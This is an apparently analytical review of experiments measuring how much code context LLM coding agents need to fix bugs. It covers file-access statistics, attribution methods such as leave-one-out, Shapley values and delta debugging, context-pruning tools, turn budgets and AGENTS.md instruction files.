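Many published comparisons cover only successful runs, and each model succeeds on different tasks. In RepoMirage, GPT-5 accessed an average of 2.15 files on the issues it resolved and 2.83 on all issues. With a resolve rate of 65 percent, that implies about 4.1 files on the issues it failed to resolve, nearly twice as many. A model's average can therefore rise or fall simply because it solves a different set of tasks. The 9 and 34 percent that Shayanfar and colleagues report for Haiku and Opus have this problem, and their comparisons between Claude and Qwen also mix the effects of the model and the scaffold.

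It is fairer to run different models on the same tasks in the same scaffold and to include the failures. The RepoMirage results for the original repositories meet these conditions:

| Model | Files accessed per issue | Resolve rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1.69 | 38.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.20 | 75.2 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 2.24 | 78.2 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 2.52 | 67.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.83 | 65.0 |
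| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.66 | 70.0 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 4.66 | 69.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17.32 | 70.6 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro accessed almost eight times as many files as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and resolved fewer issues. Of all the counts here, this is the best evidence that one model gathers more context than these tasks require. It is not conclusive, because a single search that prints lines from 15 files counts as 15 accessed files, and Gemini may search more broadly. Gemini may also need more context than Sonnet to reach the same fix.

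It is also fair to compare one model with itself at different settings, as in the reasoning-effort experiment, if the researchers also report success. A stricter test compares two models on a single task that both always solve. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* includes such a case from the Python library ytmusicapi, where Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each succeeded in all five runs. Opus averaged 25.4 exploring and reading actions, and Sol averaged 4.6. But one of Sol's commands requested the first 800 lines of a file, while Opus limited one of its searches to 20 lines of output. The two models may have seen similar amounts of code, and checking this would require counting the lines or tokens displayed.

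## Giving a model only part of the code and testing the fix

To test whether a fix depends on a particular file, researchers give a model a chosen part of the code, hide the rest, and run the project's tests on the patch it writes. This is more direct than counting what an agent read, which shows only what it did, or using a reference context, which shows only what annotators or other agents found useful. If the patch passes, the chosen part was sufficient for that model on that attempt. If it fails, the context may have lacked something, or the model may have made a mistake that it wouldn't repeat.

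These experiments begin after the search is over. Like ContextBench's annotations, they therefore give no credit for files an agent might open only to rule out a cause, such as the time-zone settings in the calendar example.

### Removing one piece at a time

The simplest design, leave-one-out, removes each unit in turn. Let $v(S)$ be the probability that the solver's patch passes when it sees the set of units $S$, and let $C$ be the full context. The score for unit $i$ is

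$$v(C) - v(C \setminus \{i\}).$$

A context of $n$ units takes $n + 1$ measurements, one with every unit present and one with each unit removed. For tasks without tests, such as answering a question from documents, *AttriBoT (2024)* uses the log-probability that the model assigns to its original answer. This measure detects small effects, but for code it would count a removal as harmful when it led the model to write a different but equally good patch.

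Suppose the solver in the calendar example always succeeds if it sees both edited files and either source of the fact about UTC. Removing files from the agent's 10 then gives these results:

| Removed | Patch passes | Leave-one-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter | no | 1 |
| Event model | no | 1 |
| Helper's file | yes | 0 |
| Test file | yes | 0 |
| Time-zone settings | yes | 0 |
| Helper's file and test file together | no | not tested |

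Leave-one-out gives the helper's file and the test file the same score as the time-zone settings, although the fix fails if both files are removed. *ContextCite (2024)*, which describes a way to trace a model's statements back to its prompt, points out that when many sources contain the same information, the response changes only if all of them are missing. Such overlap is common in repositories, where a function's tests, documentation and calling code may also show its behavior. As an agent explores more thoroughly, leave-one-out will therefore score more of its useful reading as zero.

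The Shapley value, a method from game theory, avoids these zeros. It adds the units in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the chance of success when added. In the calendar example, each edited file gets 5/12, and the helper's file and the test file get 1/12 each. The helper's file raises the chance of success only when added after both edited files and before the test file, which happens in one of every twelve orders. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems (2026)* describes the same contrast in teams of agents. If every agent has an identical clone, leave-one-out gives no agent credit because the clone can do the missing agent's work, while a reasonable method should credit both equally.

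An exact Shapley calculation for 10 files requires testing up to 1,024 subsets. *Shapley Context Pruning (2026)* therefore treats leave-one-out as a reasonable but less accurate choice when computing power is limited. Even an exact Shapley value of 1/12 doesn't show that the solver needs one of the two files and can do without the other.

### Delta debugging

Delta debugging looks for a small set of units that works, instead of scoring each unit. Programmers first used it to find which of many code changes had made a program fail, and later to shrink inputs that cause a crash. In an example from Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002), in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, the web browser Mozilla crashed after 95 user actions, and the method found 3 that were enough to cause the crash. To apply it to context, researchers replace "the program still crashes" with "the model still fixes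 the bug":

1. Split the context into two parts and try each part alone. If one is sufficient, discard the other and start again.
2. If neither is sufficient, try removing one part at a time. If what remains is sufficient, keep it and go on removing parts of the same size.
3. If no removal works, split the context into twice as many parts and repeat.
4. Stop when each part is a single unit and every removal makes the context insufficient.

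Suppose the calendar agent's files are in this order: the exporter, the event model, the helper's file, the test file, the time-zone settings and five others. These are the main trials:

| Files shown | Patch passes | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| First five | yes | discard the last five |
| Exporter, event model | no | try the other part |
| Helper's file, test file, settings | no | split into smaller parts |
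| Exporter, event model, test file, settings | yes | discard the helper's file |
| Exporter, event model, test file | yes | discard the settings |

The search takes 18 trials and ends with a minimal context of three files. It drops the helper's file only because it tries removing that file before the test file. In the opposite order, it would keep the helper's file and drop the test file. A file missing from the result may therefore still have been useful to the agent.

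The method can still be slow. Zeller's *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* gives a worst case of $n^2 + 3n$ tests for $n$ units, which is 2,650 tests for 50 segments of code. When the method is applied to an agent's context, each test requires generating at least one patch and running the project's test suite.

Language models also break an assumption that makes such searches efficient. Zeller, in *Yesterday, My Program Worked. Today, It Does Not. Why?*, calls it monotony: if a set of changes makes a program fail, any larger set that includes it does too. For context, this would mean that adding code to a sufficient context never makes it insufficient. Jia and colleagues describe a counterexample, a Django issue about the maximum length of a username field. The model fixed the issue with no supporting code and also with all the code that a retrieval system had collected. It failed when two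 compression tools discarded most of that code but kept a function that checks whether a field is hidden. The model added an unnecessary condition about hidden fields to its patch, and the tests failed. A search that relies on monotony can therefore rule out a large context that contains a smaller, sufficient one.

A lucky pass can cause the opposite mistake by making the search permanently discard a needed unit. Suppose a solver has a 20 percent chance of passing whenever a needed unit is missing, and each trial is a single attempt. Over ten such trials, the chance of making this mistake at least once is 89 percent. Requiring three passes out of five attempts in each trial lowers that chance to 45 percent, which is still high.

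### Small sufficient contexts for 3,157 bugs

Jia and colleagues searched for minimal contexts for a sample of 10,000 bugs, using a fairly small model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, as the solver. A genetic algorithm first looks for any selection of files and functions that lets the model fix the bug. It starts with a group of candidate selections, combines the better ones, makes random changes, and stops at the first selection that works. Delta debugging then shrinks that selection by removing files, functions and finally blocks of statements. The method replaces hidden code with a note giving the number of omitted lines, to show the model that code is missing.

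When the researchers skipped the genetic algorithm, the number of bugs with a minimal context fell by 53 percent. For many of the bugs that dropped out, the model presumably failed with all the retrieved code and succeeded with less. Some of those successes may have been luck, because the genetic algorithm involves many tries.

The search succeeded for 3,157 of the 10,000 bugs. For these, retrieval supplied an average of 49.6 code segments, such as methods and class headers, and the minimal contexts kept 4.15, or 8.4 percent. The share kept was above 11 percent when retrieval returned 20 segments or fewer, and below 2 percent when it returned more than 200. The amount of code needed therefore seems to grow much more slowly than the amount retrieved. But these figures cover only the bugs that a small model could fix, and the other two thirds might require more code.

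A minimal context can differ from what an annotator would mark. For a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, the developers' patch uses a stored value called `_original_dpi`. The minimal context doesn't contain that name, but it includes a line showing how the program computes the figure's scale, and a model given this line wrote its own correct fix.

The search is still biased towards the developers' solution. It first tries to remove code that is outside the files changed by the gold patch, that the failing tests don't run, or that shares few names with the patch. In the calendar example, it would probably keep the helper's file, which runs whenever a failing test exports an event, and drop the test file.

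This search needs the gold patch and the tests, so it can't help with a new bug. Jia and colleagues therefore used its results to train SWEzze, a small model that predicts which segments to keep. They tested it on the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with three other models as solvers:

| Solver | Resolved with no supporting code | With all retrieved code | With SWEzze's selection | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
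| GPT-5.2 | 262 | 266 | 289 | 6.55× |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 231 | 239 | 261 | 6.03× |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 193 | 200 | 210 | 5.95× |

Supplying all the retrieved code led to 4 to 8 more resolved issues than supplying none of it, while supplying only SWEzze's selection led to 17 to 30 more. Some of the retrieved code was apparently useful, and the rest cancelled most of the benefit. Jia and colleagues also report that contexts found with one model helped three others, so the usefulness of code seems to depend more on the bug than on the model. This doesn't show that the selections were minimal for any of the three.

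Compression can also fail for reasons unrelated to missing information. The researchers examined 30 issues that GPT-5.2 fixed with the full code but not after compression. They attributed 17 of the failures to broken syntax, 8 to poor choices between similar pieces of code, and 5 to distracting code. The syntax failures, more than half of the sample, resulted from how a tool had cut the code, so they are weak evidence that the missing lines contained something the task required.

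### Whole files or only the edited code

Sam-Bodden tested how much code a model needs once it knows which files to change. The experiment used 70 of the 71 tasks in SWE-bench Verified whose gold patch changes at least two files. Claude Sonnet 4.6 received the issue and code from those files. It had one attempt to write a fix, with up to two retries if its edits didn't match the existing text.

| Code shown from the edited files | Average tokens | Tasks resolved |
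|---|---|---|
| Everything | 25,426 | 19 |
| Edited units in full, outlines of the rest | 8,629 | 23 |
| Edited units only | 6,876 | 25 |

An edited unit is a function or other piece of code that the gold patch changes. Both shorter versions also keep code outside any function, so the model can quote every line it might have to replace.

The longest and shortest versions led to different outcomes on 8 tasks, and the shortest did better on 7 of them. If each version were equally likely to do better on such a task, a split at least this uneven would occur with probability $2 \times (1 + 8)/2^8 = 0.07$. Sam-Bodden doesn't claim that the difference is significant.

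Even if a model did better with the short version, the cause would be unclear, because the short version also shows where to edit. Testing the model on whole files with the edit locations marked would separate the benefit of knowing where to edit from the benefit of removing irrelevant text.

The comparison between the two shorter versions is fairer, since both reveal the locations. Sam-Bodden had predicted that outlines of the surrounding code would help, but the model resolved 4 tasks only with the outlines and 6 only without them (p = 0.75). Names and signatures from the rest of the file therefore seem to add little for a model that already knows where to edit. The result doesn't cover full definitions from other files, such as the calendar helper. Even with the best version, the model left 45 tasks unresolved, and the experiment can't show how many of those required code from elsewhere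 and how many were too hard for one attempt.

In a second experiment, Sam-Bodden used the tests for 15 classes to write 45 questions about how the classes behave. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 27 right from the source code but only 4 from short prose summaries, whether Claude or a much smaller model had written them. The experiment tested understanding, not repair, but it suggests that an agent may have good reason to reread a file after its scaffold replaces the contents with a brief summary.

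### How many tasks a comparison needs

Sam-Bodden also repeated the shortest version with identical prompts. In the repeat, the model failed 4 of the 25 tasks it had resolved and resolved 2 it had failed, so about 9 percent of the 70 outcomes changed. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 17 percent.

This noise limits what a comparison can detect. Let $d$ be the share of tasks on which two conditions give different outcomes, and $N$ the number of tasks. If the conditions are equally good, chance decides which one wins each of those tasks, and the gap between their resolve rates has a standard deviation of

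$$\sqrt{d/N}.$$

With $d$ = 0.086, that is 3.5 percentage points for 70 tasks and 1.3 for 500. About one in twenty comparisons of identical conditions on 70 tasks would therefore show a gap of roughly 7 points or more.

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true gap of $\delta$ at the usual 5 percent significance level, an experiment needs roughly

$$N \approx \frac{7.85\, d}{\delta^2}$$

tasks. Two different contexts will usually disagree on more tasks than two identical runs, so the table also gives figures for a disagreement rate of 20 percent.

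| True gap in resolve rate | Tasks needed if 8.6% of outcomes differ | Tasks needed if 20% differ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 270 | 630 |
| 3 points | 750 | 1,740 |
| 2 points | 1,690 | 3,930 |

SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so running each condition once on all of them can reliably detect differences of about 4 to 6 points, but not smaller ones. Running each task several times would reduce the random variation between runs, but it wouldn't make the tasks more varied.

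If the same noise applies to SWEzze, its gain of 10 issues for Qwen3-Coder-Next could easily be due to chance. The gains of 22 and 23 issues for the other two models are more convincing, particularly since all three models improved. The gain of 4 to 8 issues from supplying all the retrieved code is too small to distinguish from zero for any one model.

### Removing regions and adding irrelevant code

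Zhang and colleagues removed known useful code in steps. For each issue, they had a reference set of useful code, based on what successful runs read, with about five regions on average. They gave the same agent 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of an issue's regions and had it try to write a patch. They blanked out hidden lines in the selected files to preserve the line numbers, and hid the other files entirely. In a second condition, they replaced the missing share with random code from outside the reference set. They ran both conditions with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini on 150 easier issues and 150 harder ones.

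On the easier issues, the resolve rate stayed low with up to 50 percent of the regions and jumped between 50 and 75 percent. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a fix often needs several pieces of evidence at once. This is another reason to be careful with tests of single files, because a needed file can appear worthless if the solver lacks the other files that make it useful.

The jump also suggests that the references contain code many fixes don't need, since it came while a quarter of the regions were still hidden. However, the steps are too coarse to locate the threshold precisely. For a reference with only two regions, "75 percent" has to mean either one region or both.

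Adding random code did little harm once the solver had at least 75 percent of the relevant regions, but it lowered the resolve rate by 7 to 9 percentage points when the solver had none of them. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing evidence is a bigger problem than irrelevant code, and that explorers should therefore favor recall over small improvements in filtering.

That advice may not carry over to the surplus code that agents gather. Agents and retrieval systems pick code because it resembles the issue, so their surplus is usually harder to recognize as irrelevant than random code. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, the surplus came from a retrieval system, and removing most of it seemed to help. Padding the context with plausible but unneeded files would better test whether reading surplus code does harm.

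Two other results limit the conclusions. On the harder issues, the resolve rate changed much less with the amount of useful code, probably because these issues were too difficult for the models in any case. On the easier ones, both models did worse with a quarter of the regions than with none. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a model given no code relies on its memory of the issue, while a model given a fragment tries to fit its fix to partial evidence. If so, experiments that supply no code, including the one by Jia and colleagues, may measure the model's memory as much as the information in the issue text.

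### Finding the right file but fixing fewer issues

Experiments with a fixed amount of context can also test whether better retrieval scores lead to more fixes. In *The Recall Trap*, Adkins and Trapaidze (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Sol 12 code snippets, about 1,500 tokens in total, for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The model had one attempt and no tools. They changed one retrieval setting, which allowed either one snippet per file or several. The main retriever combined similarity of meaning, shared words and links between pieces of code.

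| | One snippet per file | Several per file |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct files shown | about 12 | about 5 |
| Share of tasks with the right file present | 0.878 | 0.806 |
| Share of the lines to be changed that were visible | 0.090 | 0.179 |
| Resolve rate, main retriever | 39.2% | 46.8% |
| Resolve rate, keyword retriever | 37.2% | 34.0% |

With the main retriever, the setting that allowed several snippets per file resolved more issues than the other setting, even though it found the right file less often. Of the 108 issues that only one setting resolved, 73 were resolved with several snippets per file (p = 0.0003). The gap was 7.6 points in the first run and 6.4 points in a repeat, so it is unlikely to be noise.

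Finding the right file rarely decided the outcome. In 60 of the 73 wins, both settings included that file, but the winning setting usually showed more of it. With at most one snippet per file, the model resolved 15 percent of issues when the right file was absent, 37 percent when the file was present but none of the lines to be changed were visible, and 68 percent when all of those lines were visible. Visibility probably doesn't account for all of that rise, because easier bugs may also be easier to retrieve code for.

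The 15 percent is surprising because every edit had to quote existing code exactly. When the model resolved an issue without seeing the right file, it must have fixed it in another file or recalled the code from training.

The result reversed with BM25, the keyword retriever. Allowing several snippets per file lowered the resolve rate by 3.2 points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 5.8). The additional snippets seldom included the lines to be changed, and the share of those lines that the model could see rose only from 5.9 to 8.8 percent. Whether it is better to see more files or more of each file seems to depend on how well the retriever chooses passages within a file.

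The setting changes several things at once, including the number of files, the amount shown from each, and the number of distracting files. Adkins and Trapaidze ruled out the explanation that the system had picked the wrong snippet from each file. A weaker model's resolve rate fell from 6.6 to 3.0 percent when they replaced each file's top-ranked snippet with a random one, and rose to 12.4 percent when they allowed several snippets per file. They did not test showing more of each file while keeping the same files.

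The advantage also came mainly from simple fixes. Across four comparisons, allowing several snippets per file gained 6.9 points on issues whose gold patch changes one file. The gain on the rest was 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. Since 86 percent of the gold patches change a single file, the overall result provides little evidence about fixes that span a project.

A further test varied the number of snippets given to another model, Qwen3.6-27B. With one snippet per file, going from 4 snippets to 40 raised the number of issues resolved, out of 499, from 43 to 44. With several snippets per file, the number rose from 67 to 90. Seeing snippets from many more files hardly helped this model, but seeing more of the files near the top of the list did. All of these results are for models that can't look any further. Adkins and Trapaidze detected no such difference when agents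 could open files themselves.

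## Cutting or adding context while an agent works

An experimenter who hides a file from a model with one attempt and no tools controls what the model can see, but an agent can open the file again. Suppose the calendar agent's scaffold deletes the helper's file from the history right after the agent prints it. The agent reopens the file, sees again that the times are in UTC, and writes the same patch one step later. The patch passes the tests even though the task required the deleted file. Because an agent can recover in this way, researchers have to measure how much extra work the recovery took as well as whether the tests passed.

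### The cost of keeping a file and of reading it twice

The model processes the whole history again at every step, so the cost of a file depends on how long it stays there. An output of $\ell$ tokens that arrives at step $s$ of a run with $T$ steps adds

$$\ell\,(T - s)$$

input tokens to the run. Xiao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Cost of LLM Agents with Trajectory Reduction*, found that an average run of the agent Trae on SWE-bench Verified took 40 steps and produced a history of 48,400 tokens. Because of the repetition, the model processed about a million input tokens.

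Suppose the helper's file has 4,000 tokens and the calendar agent reads it at step 5 of 40. If the file stays in the history, it is resent at each of the 35 remaining steps, which adds 140,000 input tokens. If the scaffold deletes it after two more steps, it adds only 8,000. If the agent then has to reread it, the second copy adds another 8,000, and the extra step resends the rest of the history, perhaps 25,000 tokens, for a total of 41,000. Deleting the file still saves 99,000 tokens even though the agent needed it again, so a large saving in tokens is weak evidence that the deleted material was unneeded.

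The saving in money is usually smaller, because providers charge less for text that hasn't changed since the previous call, and editing an early message cancels that discount for everything after it.

### How three methods decide what to drop

*SWE-Pruner* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that shortens file output before the agent sees it. The filter targets reading because reading accounted for 76 percent of the tokens in runs of mini-SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the agent prints or searches a file, it can attach a question, such as how the program handles authentication. A small model scores each token for relevance to the question, averages the scores within each line, and passes on only the lines whose average exceeds a threshold. If the agent attaches no question, it gets the full output.

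Xiao and colleagues' method, AgentDiet, edits material the agent has already seen. After each step, the scaffold checks the step two steps back. If that step is longer than 500 tokens, a cheaper model, GPT-5 mini, writes a shorter version, which the scaffold uses if it saves more than 500 tokens. In one run, a test suite had listed every passing test along with the only failure. AgentDiet cut this output from 1,995 tokens to 259 and kept the failure. The researchers had first given the agent a tool to erase old steps itself, but Claude 4 Sonnet often ignored it and kept looking for code, even when prompted to do nothing but erase.

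Masking removes context without judging its relevance. In the version by Lindenbauer and colleagues (2025), as Xiao and colleagues describe it, the scaffold deletes each tool output after ten steps and keeps the agent's own messages. Lindenbauer and colleagues say this is as efficient as having a language model summarize the history.

The table gives the main results for the first two methods. The multilingual tasks come from Multi-SWE-bench Flash, a set of 300 issues in seven languages other than Python.

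| Method and agent's model | Tasks | Change in tokens | Resolve rate (%) | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Pruner, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 500 Verified | −23% | 70.6 → 72.0 | 51.0 → 41.7 |
| SWE-Pruner, GLM 4.6 | 500 Verified | −38% | 55.4 → 56.6 | 49.3 → 36.6 |
| AgentDiet, Claude 4 Sonnet | 200 Verified | −40% | 64.5 → 66.5 | 39.6 → 40.0 |
| AgentDiet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 200 Verified | −41% | 50.5 → 52.0 | 38.0 → 37.4 |
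| AgentDiet, Claude 4 Sonnet | 300 multilingual | −40% | 40.0 → 39.0 | 70.4 → 70.5 |
| AgentDiet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 multilingual | −60% | 21.7 → 22.7 | 57.2 → 43.9 |

SWE-Pruner cut costs by 27 and 36 percent, and AgentDiet cut them by 21 to 36 percent after counting the cost of GPT-5 mini. No resolve rate changed by more than 2 percentage points. Chance could easily produce changes that small if about 9 percent of outcomes differ between identical runs, as in Sam-Bodden's repeat. At least on average, the agents could evidently work with much less text in their histories.

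The change in steps is harder to interpret. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop with SWE-Pruner to fewer repeated reads and more decisive work. The drop in the last row has a different cause. With a very long history, Gemini 2.5 Pro often repeated invalid tool calls until it reached the 100-step limit, and AgentDiet reduced the number of runs that hit this limit from 66 to 26.

Fewer steps can also mean that an agent stopped with too little information. On a sample of 50 tasks, Wang and colleagues compared SWE-Pruner with four other ways of shortening what the agent reads. All five reduced the average number of steps from 52 to between 40 and 44. The resolve rate was 62 percent for the unmodified agent, 64 percent with SWE-Pruner, and 50 to 56 percent with the other four. Each task is worth 2 percentage points, so the ranking is rough, but all four of the other methods scored below the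 unmodified agent.

### Agents that recover what they lost

SWE-Pruner had a different effect when the task was to answer questions about a repository. With GLM 4.6, the filter cut tokens by 29 to 54 percent across three repositories, but the number of steps rose by 29 to 41 percent. Wang and colleagues found in the runs that the model opened more files before answering, which token counts alone would not show. A language model's ratings of GLM's answers stayed the same for one repository and fell slightly for the other two. Claude Sonnet 4.5's step counts barely changed.

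Xiao and colleagues tested cruder deletion on 100 Verified tasks. Each condition below changed only outputs longer than 500 tokens, and only after two further steps. Tokens and cost are relative to the unmodified agent.

| Treatment of long outputs | Input tokens | Cost | Tasks resolved | Steps per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in full | 1.00 | 1.00 | 65 | 39.7 |
| Shortened by GPT-5 mini | 0.59 | 0.78 | 65 | 38.9 |
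| 75% of tokens deleted at random | 0.64 | 0.79 | 64 | 45.0 |
| Deleted completely | 0.43 | 0.66 | 58 | 45.4 |

Random deletion barely lowered the resolve rate, but the agents took 13 percent more steps, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that agents can do without three quarters of any long output. Xiao and colleagues attribute the extra steps to agents recovering the missing information through additional tool calls. That seems likely, but they report total steps, not rereads, so some of the increase could be failed edits or repeated tests.

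Complete deletion cost the least but resolved seven fewer tasks. Some of that loss may be chance, and some may come from the limit of 50 steps per run, because an agent that spends steps on rereading can run out before it finishes the fix. The researchers used the same 100 tasks to choose AgentDiet's settings, which slightly favors GPT-5 mini in this table.

They also cite the result for complete deletion as evidence against masking. The comparison is indirect, because masking gives the agent ten steps to use an output instead of two and leaves the agent's own messages intact.

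### Never needed, or no longer needed

Xiao and colleagues read 100 of Trae's runs and found removable material in nearly all of them, which they classify as useless, redundant, or expired. Useless material, such as a list of cache files, was irrelevant from the start. Redundant material repeats what the history already contains. For example, when an agent edits a file, the edit command quotes code that the agent has already read, and the tool prints the changed code again. Expired material mattered only for an earlier step. Files that the agent opened while looking for a bug mostly expire once it finds the bug.

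Only useless material clearly counts as unneeded reading. The time-zone settings that the calendar agent checked and ruled out had expired, but they were not useless. The helper's file can also expire once the agent writes in a message that the function returns UTC, because the scaffold can then delete the file without removing the fact the agent needed. If the patch still passes, the experiment shows that the agent didn't have to keep the file, but not whether it had to read it.

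This limits what AgentDiet and masking can show about excessive gathering. AgentDiet removed 69 to 77 percent of the text in the long steps it processed. That figure mixes all three kinds of material, and GPT-5 mini often left a short note in place of what it cut, so the figure does not establish that agents gather three or four times as much as they need.

SWE-Pruner comes closer to testing need because the agent doesn't see the filtered lines unless it asks again. But the unneeded text it removes comes largely from commands that print a whole file when the agent wanted one function. This is evidence of unneeded lines within files, but it doesn't show that the agent opened unneeded files.

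### Limiting an agent to 12 turns

A researcher can also restrict how much an agent gathers. Zhuo and Liu (2026), in *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, gave an agent called Ada read-only access to six repositories and asked it to explain something about the code, such as the overall architecture or how the program implements a certain feature. Of the study's 408 runs, the main 384 cover every combination of the six repositories, four kinds of task, four models and four prompts, with one run each.

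One prompt set no special limit, and another stated a budget of 12 turns, with reminders to wrap up as the run went on. Under the budget, all four models took fewer turns, viewed fewer lines, visited fewer files and finished sooner. They also tended to do more within each turn. GPT-4.1's average time per turn rose from about 5 seconds to over 15, though delay on the provider's servers could account for part of the increase. The agents also wrote more reasoning per turn, so they may have replaced some reading with thinking.

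A third prompt told the agent to treat anything it already knew about the repository as weak intuition and to rely on evidence from the code. This hardly changed how much it read.

Language models judged the results on five points: whether the conclusion was relevant to the task, whether repository evidence supported it, whether the agent stopped at a sensible time, and whether its choices of where to look and its written synthesis each rested on evidence or on prior assumptions. Average relevance ranged only from 0.608 to 0.632 across prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score for stopping at a sensible time fell from 0.715 to 0.633 under the budget. Zhuo and Liu conclude that quality stayed largely stable and that unrestricted agents could be more efficient.

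The result is suggestive, but none of the five scores measures whether a conclusion is correct or complete. An overview that omits a major component can still be relevant and well supported. The lower score for stopping may mean that some agents stopped too early. Ada also never edited code, so the study can't show whether an agent with 12 turns would have learned enough to fix a bug. The study tested only one budget, so it can't show where quality starts to fall.

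In Zhuo and Liu's remaining 24 runs, a second model coached GPT-4.1, giving hints and rejecting conclusions it judged inadequate. The agent took 2.5 times as many turns and visited 3.4 times as many files, but its conclusions were less well supported by the code. Much of the added time went into repeated attempts to conclude, so this is weak evidence about the value of additional reading.

### Giving the agent files to start with

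If an agent searches mainly to find what it needs, giving it the right files at the start should reduce its reading. Qin and Xie tested this on 45 examples from Agent Retrieval Bench. Codex with GPT-5.5 could list folders, search, read files and submit a final set of three files, using at most 16 tool calls. The conditions differed only in which files it received at the start.

| Starting files | Tokens supplied | Tokens read afterwards | Tool calls | Saw a labeled file (%) | F1 of final set |
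|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2,137 | 3.7 | 51 | 0.32 |
| Random, none labeled as needed | 2,428 | 3,682 | 8.5 | 73 | 0.34 |
| Retrieved by shared words | 3,061 | 2,244 | 6.2 | 80 | 0.40 |
| Retrieved by similar meaning | 3,204 | 2,048 | 5.5 | 76 | 0.37 |
| Retrieved by meaning and code structure | 3,299 | 1,857 | 5.4 | 80 | 0.40 |
| Oracle: the labeled files | 1,781 | 1,736 | 4.2 | 100 | 0.63 |

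Giving the agent random starting files more than doubled its number of tool calls. The agent also found a needed file more often, apparently because it searched for longer. Without any starting files, it stopped after about four calls, and in nearly half of the examples it had found none of the labeled files. The agent's usual amount of reading was therefore often too little in this setting.

When the agent started with retrieved files, it processed about 2.4 times as many tokens, counting those files, as it did with no starting files, and it made more calls. Even the oracle agent made slightly more calls than the agent with no starting files. It may have been checking for other relevant files, since it had no tool for confirming that the set it was given was complete.

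The oracle's F1 of 0.63 may be close to the maximum, even though it looks low. Examples of these kinds average about 1.4 labeled files, so an agent that always submits three files will usually include at least one unlabeled file.

Qin and Xie call this a pilot, with one run per example in each condition, and warn against ranking the retrieval methods by such small differences. The agent wrote no patches, so the experiment can't show whether any of the additional reading would have helped it make a fix.

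### Instruction files that increase exploration

Many developers add a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md to a repository to give coding agents instructions and an overview of the code. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help. They ran four combinations of agent and model on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and on 138 new tasks from 12 less popular repositories whose developers had written such a file. Each agent attempted every task once without a file and once with a file that a language model had generated. It also attempted the new tasks once with the developers' own file.

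| File and tasks | Change in success rate (points) | p-value | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, SWE-bench Lite | −0.5 | 0.87 | +20% |
| Generated, new tasks | −2.0 | 0.37 | +23% |
| Written by developers, new tasks | +2.4 | 0.21 | about +19% |

With the instruction files, agents searched more, read more files and ran more tests. They did not reach the files that the reference fix changes any sooner, although nearly all the generated instruction files for three of the four models included an overview of the repository. GPT-5.1 mini took significantly longer to reach those files. It often searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes repeatedly, even though the scaffold had already put the text in its context.

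The agents followed instructions, using the package manager uv about 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Some of the additional activity may therefore be what the developers wanted, such as more thorough testing or adherence to project conventions, which may not count toward passing the benchmark's tests. The additional exploration did not detectably help the agents pass those tests.

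The p-value implies that the result for developers' files is compatible with anywhere from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 6, so it doesn't rule out a gain. Developers' files also did better than generated ones (p = 0.038), so the contents of the file seem to matter.

### When free reading makes the starting context matter less

Adkins and Trapaidze compared giving a model one code snippet per file with giving it several. The two selections had led to clearly different resolve rates when a model had one attempt and no tools. They then gave the same selections to an agent running Claude Sonnet 5, which could open and edit any file for up to ten turns but had no search tool. The agent resolved 65.9 percent of 499 tasks with one snippet per file and 64.5 percent with several (p = 0.45).

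The likely explanation is that the agent opened whatever the snippets had left out. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the earlier difference came from a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Sonnet 5 might have been less sensitive to the selection even without file access. Testing one model with and without file access would settle the question.

In an earlier draft, Adkins and Trapaidze reported a gain of 18.2 points for agents that received several snippets per file. They withdrew the result after finding that a default setting had assigned Claude Sonnet 5 to one condition and Claude Opus 4.8 to the other. They now check the model in every run before grading.

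### Designing a test of whether the material was needed

A non-significant result may only mean that the experiment was too small. To claim that a removal is harmless, researchers should decide beforehand how large a loss in the resolve rate they would accept, and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. Suppose both conditions run on the same $N$ tasks, with $b$ tasks resolved only after the change and $c$ resolved only before it. The change in the resolve rate and its approximate 95 percent confidence interval are

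$$\Delta = \frac{b - c}{N}, \qquad \Delta \pm 1.96\,\frac{\sqrt{b + c}}{N}.$$

If $m$ is the largest acceptable loss, the whole interval has to lie above $-m$.

For the agents with free access to files, $b$ was 28 and $c$ was 35, so switching to several snippets per file changed the resolve rate by −1.4 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 1.7. The switch passes if the margin for acceptable loss is 5 points, but the same data are inconclusive if it is 3. Researchers who choose the margin after seeing the interval can therefore get whichever answer they prefer. Adkins and Trapaidze set a 5-point margin in advance for a separate comparison between retrievers, and they note that failing such a test isn't evidence of a difference.

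AgentDiet's 2-point gain on 200 tasks is uncertain because the sample is small. If 20 percent of outcomes differed between conditions, the confidence interval for the gain would run from about −4 to 8 points.

Repeated runs would show which tasks reliably depend on the removed material, which an average can hide. In Qin and Xie's 45 examples, starting with random files instead of no files improved the final selection in 12 and worsened it in 15, but the average score barely changed. Each example was run only once, so we can't tell which of these changes were caused by the files and which by chance variation between runs.

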